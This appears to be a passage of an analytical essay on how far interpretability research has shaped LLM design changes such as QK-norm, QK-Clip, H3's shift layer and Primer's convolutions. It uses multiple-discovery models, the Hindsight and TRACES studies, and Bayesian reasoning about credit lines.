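Moonshot AI met the problem while scaling up Muon for Kimi K2. In a mid-sized trial, attention scores soon exceeded 1,000. Moonshot decided against QK-norm because K2 uses multi-head latent attention (MLA), which avoids rebuilding the full key $W_K c_j$ from the cached vector $c_j$ when generating text. With QK-norm, leaving aside the separate part of the key that encodes position, the comparison would become

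$$\hat q \cdot \frac{W_K c_j}{\text{rms}(W_K c_j)} = \frac{(W_K^{\top}\hat q)\cdot c_j}{\text{rms}(W_K c_j)}$$

where rms is the root mean square. The model can compute the top of the fraction from the stored vector, but the bottom depends on the size of the full key, which differs for every token and head.

This was probably inconvenient rather than impossible. A model could store the sizes as well. In a design like DeepSeek-V3's, that would add 128 numbers per token in each layer to the 576 already stored. *QK-Normed MLA* (2026) has since presented a way to normalise keys without storing them in full.

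Moonshot chose to shrink the weights instead. After each training step, QK-Clip checks the largest score $S_{\max}$ that each head has produced. If it exceeds a threshold $\tau$, which Moonshot set at 100, the software rescales that head's weights. In ordinary attention, the correction is

$$W_Q \leftarrow \sqrt{\frac{\tau}{S_{\max}}}\;W_Q, \qquad W_K \leftarrow \sqrt{\frac{\tau}{S_{\max}}}\;W_K$$

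If a head's largest score were 400, both of its matrices would be halved, bringing the score back to 100. Heads below the threshold stay as they are. *Motif 3* (2026), the report on another model trained with Muon, explains that developers who share keys between heads have to divide the correction differently. The check adds almost no computation because the usual attention software already tracks the largest scores.

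In K2's main run, the maximum score rose to the cap of 100, stayed there for roughly the first 30% of training and then came down without further clipping. Moonshot reported no loss spikes over 15.5 trillion tokens. QK-Clip held the scores down, but Moonshot didn't train a second K2 without it, so the run doesn't show how badly training would have gone otherwise.

QK-Clip also does not appear in the finished architecture. Someone comparing the released code of Qwen3 and K2 would find QK-norm only in Qwen3, and could easily conclude that Alibaba alone had guarded against growing attention scores.

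### Measures that DeepSeek can't fully explain

DeepSeek could use QK-norm in V4 because all the heads in a layer share one stored entry per block of tokens and use it directly as the key, so there are no separate keys to rebuild. The limit QK-norm places on attention scores follows largely from its formula, but showing that it made V4's training more stable would require a training run without QK-norm.

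V4 still had loss spikes, which DeepSeek stopped by using slightly older parameters to choose experts and by capping the values inside SwiGLU. It admits it can't fully explain why these remedies work. For the first, the software loads each batch of text early so that it can work out the expert choices in advance. Training in this mode takes about 20% longer, so DeepSeek turned it on only after a spike, rolled training back a short way, and later returned to normal training.

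DeepSeek describes the problem as a vicious cycle. It may mean that extreme values in the mixture-of-experts layers send tokens to different experts, and that the new routing produces more extreme values. A delay would interrupt such a loop, but DeepSeek presents no experiment that isolates it.

DeepSeek's second remedy was to keep the linear part of SwiGLU between −10 and 10 and cap the gate's input at 10 throughout training, so no entry of their product can exceed about 100. It cites OpenAI's gpt-oss for the technique. A cap obviously removes extreme values, but it's not obvious why those values arose or why removing them left performance intact, as DeepSeek says it did.

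### Understanding or debugging?

Some people would count all this as mechanistic understanding. A rising loss shows only that something has gone wrong. Finding out that attention scores are the problem requires looking inside the network, and the location of the fault then suggests a remedy. Wortsman and colleagues also ruled out two explanations for why the scores grow, forced the scores to chosen values to see what happened, and correctly predicted a failure in a larger model. Interpretability researchers use similar methods. Olsson and colleagues, for example, altered the keys in small models to test whether induction heads caused in-context learning.

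The opposing view is that fixing an unstable run is ordinary debugging. Engineers have long monitored the size of the numbers in a network, as Meta's team did with OPT, without calling it interpretability. QK-norm works the same way whether an attention head links pronouns to names or does nothing useful, so engineers can apply it without knowing what the head does.

Researchers also use the word "mechanistic" for explanations of training, so the word alone doesn't show that a fix used interpretability. Wortsman and colleagues noticed that gradients shrank as models grew, until they were close to $10^{-8}$, the constant that AdamW adds to the denominator of each update. When the two are equal, the update is half its proper size. Lowering the constant to $10^{-15}$ improved the loss of a 4.8-billion-parameter model. Their "mechanistic explanation" for the shrinking is that the final normalisation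 layer divides by the size of the vector it receives, so the gradient passing back through the layer gets smaller as that vector grows. This is a real mechanism, and knowing it could save a training run, but it doesn't explain how the model predicts a word.

I think the second view is closer to what people usually mean by interpretability, but the boundary isn't always clear. Moonshot's threshold of 100 would mark Qwen2.5's scores of 4,800 as a fault, but only 26 to 28 of the model's 784 heads exceed it, all of them attention-sink heads, and the scores barely changed during further training. Knowing that a head acts as a sink is a reason to hesitate before treating its high scores as an error, so understanding what a head does could affect a decision about stability.

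### How the definition changes the count

The table applies three definitions to seven design changes. A change meets the broadest definition if someone examined a network's internal values and this informed the change, according to its developers or the work they cite. The middle definition also requires an explanation of the fault or limitation that the change addresses. The narrowest requires that explanation to cover what some part of the network computes.

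| Design change | Internal values examined | Problem explained | Computation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| QK-norm in the 22-billion-parameter vision model | Yes | Yes | No |
| QK-Clip in Kimi K2 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Delayed routing in DeepSeek-V4 | Yes | No | No |
| Capped SwiGLU in DeepSeek-V4 | Yes | No | No |
| Learned bias in gpt-oss | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Shift layer in H3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
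| Engram | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Total** | **7** | **5** | **3** |

The same seven changes therefore total seven, five or three. These totals aren't success rates, because the cases were chosen for their possible links to research on model internals. The last three rows also rely on what the developers chose to cite. Of those three, the gpt-oss bias is the most doubtful, since Miller's argument for it didn't need a trained model.

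The total also depends on what counts as a separate change. DeepSeek-V4 has the same kind of learned bias as gpt-oss. DeepSeek calls this bias a "trick" and credits it to OpenAI and to Xiao's work on attention sinks. Counting each model that uses a design separately would raise the narrowest total to four. The broadest count might also include Muon, depending on when Jordan and his collaborators examined the updates from ordinary optimisers.

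The narrowest definition is the most useful for deciding whether published interpretability research speeds up the development of more capable models. Labs would monitor their attention scores even if nobody had studied induction heads, because failed runs are expensive. The middle definition is better suited to asking whether understanding a network helps engineers more than blind search does. QK-norm is good evidence that it does, because Wortsman and colleagues used their measurements to predict which model would fail before they trained it.

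## Would the same changes have been found without the insight?

An insight's counterfactual contribution depends on whether anyone would have found the same change without it and, if so, how much later. Research on induction heads may have given H3's developers the idea for their shift layer, but if another team would have built the same layer a month later, the research made little difference because it gained the field only a month. If an insight brings a 5% saving in training compute forward by six months, a lab that spends $100 million a month on training saves $30 million, even if someone would eventually have found the change anyway.

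Nobody knows the delay, but we can describe it with a rate. Suppose other people would find the change at a steady rate of $\lambda$ per year, and that it stays useful for $T$ years before a better design replaces it. The chance that nobody else has found it after $t$ years is $e^{-\lambda t}$, so the expected number of years gained is

$$\int_0^T e^{-\lambda t}\,dt = \frac{1-e^{-\lambda T}}{\lambda}$$

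If a design change has a useful life of two years and others would have needed six months on average to find it ($\lambda = 2$), the insight gains 0.49 years. If they would have needed ten years on average ($\lambda = 0.1$), it gains 1.81 years, close to the full two years it would gain if nobody else ever found the change. When designs go out of date this quickly, it hardly matters whether others would have found the change much later or never.

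No public source can record how much later a change would have been found without the insight. A logbook may show that a finding prompted a change, but not what the engineers would have tried next if they hadn't read about it. The engineers can only guess. We can't compare them with a lab that missed the finding either, since labs read the same papers and hire one another's staff. The remaining evidence is indirect, mainly whether other people found the same thing independently, how many alternatives the engineers would have had to try, and whether a computer finds it by trial and error.

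### Multiple discovery

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently, including calculus and the theory of natural selection. They argued that inventions become more or less inevitable once a culture has the ingredients. Robert Merton took up the subject in 1961, having studied 264 multiple discoveries with Elinor Barber. Of these, 179 involved two discoverers, 51 three and 17 four.

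Merton later reported that in about a third of these cases the discoveries were at least ten years apart, so an inevitable discovery can still be long delayed. He also thought that an exceptional scientist does alone what would otherwise take many people, which implies that such a scientist saves time.

These lists can't show how common multiple discovery is, because they leave out everything that only one person found. In 1963 the historian Derek de Solla Price compared Merton's counts with a simple model in which a thousand blindfolded people each reach for one of a thousand apples. The probability that $k$ people reach for a given apple is close to

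$$P(k) = \frac{e^{-1}}{k!}$$

About 368 apples attract nobody, 368 attract one person, 184 attract two and 61 attract three. The model's ratio of pairs to triples is 3.0, and Merton's was 3.5. If one person had stayed away, somebody else would have reached for the same apple with probability $1 - e^{-1}$, or 63%. On this model, more than a third of discoveries would not have been made without their discoverer.

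That probably underestimates how replaceable AI researchers are. A team that sees a rival's preprint tends to drop its own version, so many near-discoveries go unrecorded. But some apparent multiples are different discoveries. The economist Jacob Schmookler objected in 1966 that many of the listed inventions were only of the same general kind.

Independent discovery also doesn't guarantee adoption. Evan Miller proposed adding 1 to softmax's denominator in 2023, but PyTorch's attention module had offered an equivalent option since 2019. The option, `add_zero_attn`, appends an all-zero key and value. Every query scores 0 against that key, which adds $\exp(0) = 1$ to the denominator, and the zero value adds nothing to the output. Llama and Qwen3 nevertheless use ordinary softmax. Models had also developed a substitute during training, since an attention sink already works as a gate. Sink research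 could still have given OpenAI a reason to build that function into the architecture.

Muon has a similar history. Its basic idea was in print by 2016, but labs adopted it only after Jordan's version set records in 2024. If we assumed that the change would have been made as soon as the idea was published, we would conclude that Jordan's work saved no time, even though developers had not taken up the idea for eight years.

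### Primer's search by trial and error

Automated search shows most directly what trial and error can find without an explanation. *Primer* (So, Mańke and colleagues, 2021) describes a program at Google that searched for a better transformer by evolution. The program represented a layer as a list of basic instructions, such as adding numbers or multiplying matrices. Attention was not one of the instructions, but the program could build it from them. It repeatedly made a random change to a design that had done well, trained the result and added it to the pool.

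Each design had a training budget of 24 hours on Google's TPUv2 processors, and the program judged it by its perplexity on a standard collection of sentences. A change that slowed down each training step could still win if the model learned enough more from every step. To save compute, the team stopped weak candidates early and used the first 7 hours as a guide to the full 24. The average candidate then took only about 1.1 hours, so testing 25,000 of them took roughly

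$$25{,}000 \times 1.1 \approx 27{,}500 \text{ hours}$$

instead of 600,000. That is about a quarter of the processor-hours that Hugging Face spent on ablations for SmolLM3, and on much older chips. Blind search at this scale was well within a large lab's means in 2021.

Two changes accounted for most of the improvement. One was to square the output of ReLU. The other was a short convolution after the projections that make the queries, keys and values. For entry $c$ of the key at position $j$, it computes

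$$k'_{j,c} = w_{0,c}\,k_{j,c} + w_{1,c}\,k_{j-1,c} + w_{2,c}\,k_{j-2,c}$$

and it does the same for queries and values, with separate weights. So and colleagues report that at 500 million parameters the discovered model matched a standard transformer with less than a quarter of the training compute. At 1.9 billion it needed about a third.

Primer's convolution includes the smeared keys of Olsson and colleagues as a special case. Setting $w_0 = \sigma(\alpha)$, $w_1 = 1 - \sigma(\alpha)$ and $w_2 = 0$ for every entry of a head's keys, and leaving its queries and values unchanged, gives exactly their formula. A one-layer model with Primer's convolution can therefore represent an induction head, whether or not training produces one. Smeared keys can't represent every such convolution, because they mix only two tokens, in positive proportions that add up to one and apply to the whole head. Primer's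 convolution reaches one token further back, can subtract as well as add, and treats each entry separately. In a head with 64 entries, it has $3 \times 3 \times 64 = 576$ weights, compared with one for the smeared key.

The paper appeared in September 2021, before anyone had published a description of induction heads. For this component, then, we know that trial and error could find it without the insight, because it did. The search also came close to rediscovering Shazeer's gated layers. One of them multiplies $Ux$ by $\max(Vx, 0)$, and if the matrices $U$ and $V$ are the same, that becomes

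$$Ux \otimes \max(Ux, 0) = \max(Ux, 0)^2$$

which is squared ReLU. So and colleagues point out this equivalence themselves. Shazeer is one of them, but the program had no access to his reasoning, only to the same arithmetic.

We can't conclude from Primer that search would also have produced H3. Its search had to start from copies of the transformer, because 78% of random programs of the same length became numerically unstable within five minutes of training. People had therefore already supplied attention, normalisation and the overall layout. The search also used passages of only 64 tokens, where attention takes little compute. H3's developers wanted to replace most of the attention in a model so that it could handle long texts, and Primer's test did not reward that.

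Primer shows that induction-head research wasn't needed to invent the convolution, though the research could still have affected how soon people put it into a new kind of model. Not everyone used the convolution once it had been found, and neither Llama nor Qwen3 has one in its attention layers.

### When language models propose the designs

More recent systems use language models to suggest changes instead of making them at random. *Language Modeling by Language Models* (Cheng, Clark and Richardson, 2025) describes one called Genesys. One model proposes an altered design, another criticises the proposal, and others write the code. Software then checks that the design runs, learns and doesn't use later tokens when processing earlier ones. Genesys trains the designs that pass at 14 million parameters, then trains fewer and fewer of the better ones at larger sizes, up to 350 million.

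Genesys trained 1,062 new designs. The best outperformed comparable human designs, including GPT-2 and Mamba-2, on six of nine common benchmarks. This shows that the system can produce competitive models, but it is weak evidence that they are better. If each benchmark were a coin toss, a design would win at least six of nine about a quarter of the time, and Cheng and colleagues had about a thousand designs to choose from.

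Genesys is hard to use as evidence on the counterfactual question because its proposals draw on existing research. It has a library of 297 papers about language models, with code, and can search the academic literature for more. If it proposed something like H3's shift layer, the idea might have come from a paper inspired by induction heads. Even without the library, the language models behind it would have learned about such work in training.

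ASI-Arch, which Yixiu Liu and colleagues described in July 2025, has the same limitation but gives some evidence about where ideas come from. It ran 1,773 experiments and reported 106 designs that improved on its starting point, many of them built from familiar parts such as gates and convolutions. A language model traced about half the ideas in the best designs to human papers and most of the rest to analysis of the system's own earlier experiments. It classified less than a tenth as original. These labels are rough, but they suggest that even automated search benefits a good deal from analysing why earlier attempts succeeded or failed.

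A better test would give such a system only what people knew before the discovery. Researchers could train a language model on text from before December 2021, limit its library to the same period and see whether it proposes a shift layer. They could estimate $\lambda$ from repeated runs, at least for that system and budget. A success would be informative, but the model might fail only because it was too weak.

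### How much searching can an insight save?

People who give understanding more credit can accept all of this and still argue that insight helps labs find useful changes sooner. Suppose a lab has 1,000 possible changes to test, only one of which helps, and each test takes a day and a half on one machine, like Hugging Face's ablations. Testing them in random order takes about 500 tests, or two years, on average. If an insight narrows the list to ten, the average falls to about eight days.

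A lab with 100 machines would find the useful change in about eight days by blind search, or in a day and a half with the insight. The insight therefore saves a rich lab about a week, compared with two years for a university group. Since rich labs build the most capable models, a small group's account of how much an insight helped may greatly overstate its effect on the development of those models.

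Compute helps less when two changes work only in combination. A list of 1,000 changes contains 499,500 pairs, and 100 machines would need an average of ten years to find the right pair. Evolution has trouble with such pairs too, because it usually keeps a change only if it already does some good. H3 looks a little like such a case, because its shift layer achieves little without the parts around it. Someone who understood how an induction head works would have had a reason to try the parts together.

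Blind search also produces more false alarms. At the usual 5% threshold, about 50 of the 999 useless changes would pass the first test by chance and need retesting, compared with fewer than one on a list of ten.

Understanding may also help predict where a change will work. Primer's search kept several features that suited only the conditions in which it ran. A much wider feed-forward layer helped a great deal at 35 million parameters but less in larger models. A set of learned multipliers improved perplexity on texts of fixed length but couldn't be applied to texts of varying length. The search also multiplied some internal values by −1.12, which made no meaningful difference. Someone with a good theory might have rejected these features at once. So and colleagues managed without one by running ablations in two codebases and recommending only the two changes that helped most reliably. Testing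 can therefore substitute for theory if a team has the resources to do enough of it.

The most interesting possibility is that an insight leads to a design that nobody would otherwise have thought to test. Engram and H3 may be examples, but this is hard to establish from published work because a finished design tends to look more obvious than it was. Two studies offer partial tests. Olsson and colleagues used an explanation to predict what smeared keys would do to one-layer models, and Wortsman and colleagues used one to predict which larger model would fail. Both made their predictions before running the experiments, but neither measured how long others would have needed to find the same changes without the insight.

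A contest could test whether the insight made a difference. The organisers might give a randomly chosen half of the teams an unpublished finding about how models work, then record how quickly each half reached a target loss. Something like the nanoGPT speedrun would work well because its runs are short and its rules already require repeated results. If the informed teams consistently finished weeks earlier, that would be much better evidence than any number of papers crediting such findings. Researchers could also repeat Primer's search on long texts, starting from an early state-space model, and see whether it finds H3. If 25,000 candidates included nothing close to H3, I would find the claim that induction heads mattered considerably more convincing.

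### Hindsight and TRACES

Two American studies tried to settle a similar argument in the 1960s by tracing finished technologies back to research. The Department of Defense wanted to know whether the research it paid for had improved its weapons. Its final report, *Project HINDSIGHT* (Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, 1969), covers 20 systems, including the Minuteman and Polaris missiles, naval mines and a transport aircraft. Teams compared most of these systems with older ones built for roughly the same purpose and looked for the science and technology that the newer ones added. They traced each addition back to the "events" in which somebody had an idea and tested it.

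Results published in 1967 classed 91% of the events as technology and 9% as science. Only 0.3%, or about two of the 710 events, came from undirected science, meaning research done to extend knowledge rather than to solve an assigned problem.

The National Science Foundation, which pays for much of America's basic research, commissioned a reply called *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science* (TRACES), published in 1968. TRACES studied the origins of five innovations and gave about 70% of the credit to "non-mission" research, meaning work motivated by the search for knowledge.

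| | Hindsight | TRACES |
|---|---|---|
| **Sponsor** | Department of Defense | National Science Foundation |
| **Cases** | 20 military systems, mostly compared with predecessors | Magnetic ferrites, the video recorder, the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope and matrix isolation |
| **How far back** | 1945 | The 1850s |
| **Events** | 710 | 341 |
| **Share from research with no application in mind** | 0.3% | About 70% |

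The usual explanation is that the studies looked back over different periods. TRACES follows the research behind ferrites, which early computers used for memory, from crystal chemistry in 1895 to the early 1950s, so a study that looked back only to 1945 would have missed most of it. Non-mission research in TRACES peaked 20 to 30 years before the innovation. The Hindsight report itself found that directed basic research took about nine years to reach a weapon, while some undirected research took 20 or more.

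But TRACES's own figures suggest that the horizon explains only part of the gap. About 70% of its non-mission events had happened more than 20 years before the innovation, compared with 38% of events in research with a specific application in mind. Out of every 100 events, roughly 70 were non-mission, 20 were mission-oriented and 10 were development work. If we apply a 20-year limit and assume that all the development work falls inside it, the non-mission share becomes

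$$\frac{70 \times 0.30}{70 \times 0.30 + 20 \times 0.62 + 10} = \frac{21}{43.4} \approx 48\%$$

A ten-year limit would exclude 85% of the non-mission events and 62% of the mission-oriented ones, but non-mission events would still make up 37% of those left. That is far more than 0.3%, or even the 9% that Hindsight attributed to science of every kind.

The rest of the difference probably comes mostly from the choice of cases. A new missile shares most of its science with the old one, and Hindsight counted only what the new one added. It therefore left out Newton's laws if both missiles relied on them. TRACES chose largely new technologies, such as the pill, which had no predecessor, so the earlier discoveries behind it counted. Definitions also matter, because each TRACES team classified its own events without detailed common rules.

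Both sponsors also got an answer that suited them. Lane (2023), in *Project Hindsight Versus Traces*, sides with the Department of Defense and calls the National Science Foundation's studies "very unscientific". TRACES deserves some suspicion, since its sponsor had a budget to defend and five hand-picked cases prove little. But the Department of Defense was also judging its own spending, and its report makes more cautious claims than many people who cite it. In it, the Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering warns against using the findings to judge the value of the whole base of knowledge. The Office doubts that someone who didn't know quantum physics could have invented the transistor just by looking for a better amplifier.

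The same choices affect any count of what interpretability has contributed to AI. Comparing Qwen3's attention code with Llama's is a Hindsight-style exercise, which counts QK-norm but nothing that the two models share. Tracing an unusual design such as H3 is closer to TRACES. A longer horizon may have the opposite effect here, though, because research on the insides of transformers is so young. Tracing Mamba back two years from its 2023 release leads to H3 and induction heads, but going back 30 years adds the gates of recurrent networks, which reduces interpretability's share.

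Neither study tried to measure counterfactual contribution, so an event counted the same whether it was indispensable or a rival would have done the same work a week later. Shapley averages would divide the credit more evenly among the events, but calculating them would also require judging what would have happened without each one.

### How much should a credit line count?

Evidence about influence usually starts with a sentence in which developers credit an insight. Bayes' rule shows how far such a sentence should move us. Suppose, purely for illustration, that before reading the paper we put the odds that the insight mattered at 1:4, a probability of 20%. "Mattered" here means that it changed what the developers built or when they built it. Suppose also that they are twice as likely to print the credit line if it mattered as if it didn't, since people also cite work to be polite or to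 make a hunch look well founded. Then

$$\text{odds after reading} = \frac{1}{4} \times 2 = \frac{1}{2}$$

which is a probability of 1/3. The credit line has helped, but the insight still probably didn't matter. If it gained six months in the cases where it did, the expected gain is two months.

Now suppose the paper's author gives an interview and credits the insight again. It is tempting to double the odds a second time, which would bring them to 1:1 and the probability to 50%. That would be right only if the interview were independent of the paper. An author who has already credited an insight in print will nearly always repeat it, whether or not it is true. If the chance of repeating it is 95% when the insight mattered and 90% when it didn't, the odds become

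$$\frac{1}{2} \times \frac{0.95}{0.90} \approx 0.53$$

and the probability rises only from 33% to about 35%. A third and a fourth interview would add even less.

The interview is more informative if the author stops crediting the insight. On the same figures, that happens 5% of the time if the insight mattered and 10% if it didn't, which halves the odds that it mattered and returns the probability to 20%. An interviewer therefore learns more by asking what the team had tried before it read about the insight than by asking the author to retell the story.

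A source that doesn't depend on the author's later account can be much stronger evidence. If the insight appears in a log entry dated before the first successful run, and such an entry is five times as likely if the insight mattered as if it didn't, the odds that it mattered rise from 1:2 to 5:2, a probability of 71%. This assumes that the entry would be just as informative without the credit line, which is reasonable if the person who wrote the log had no paper to promote.

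Dependence between sources is easy to miss when they have different names on them. H3, Hyena and Mamba each credit work on induction heads, but the credits are not independent, because Tri Dao co-wrote all three papers and the later two build on H3. Doubling the odds for each paper would raise them from 1:4 to 2:1, a probability of 67%. If the second and third credits mostly repeat the first, the probability should be only a little above 1/3. Blog posts and surveys that quote these papers add almost no evidence, because their writers would have said the same thing whether or not the credit was deserved.
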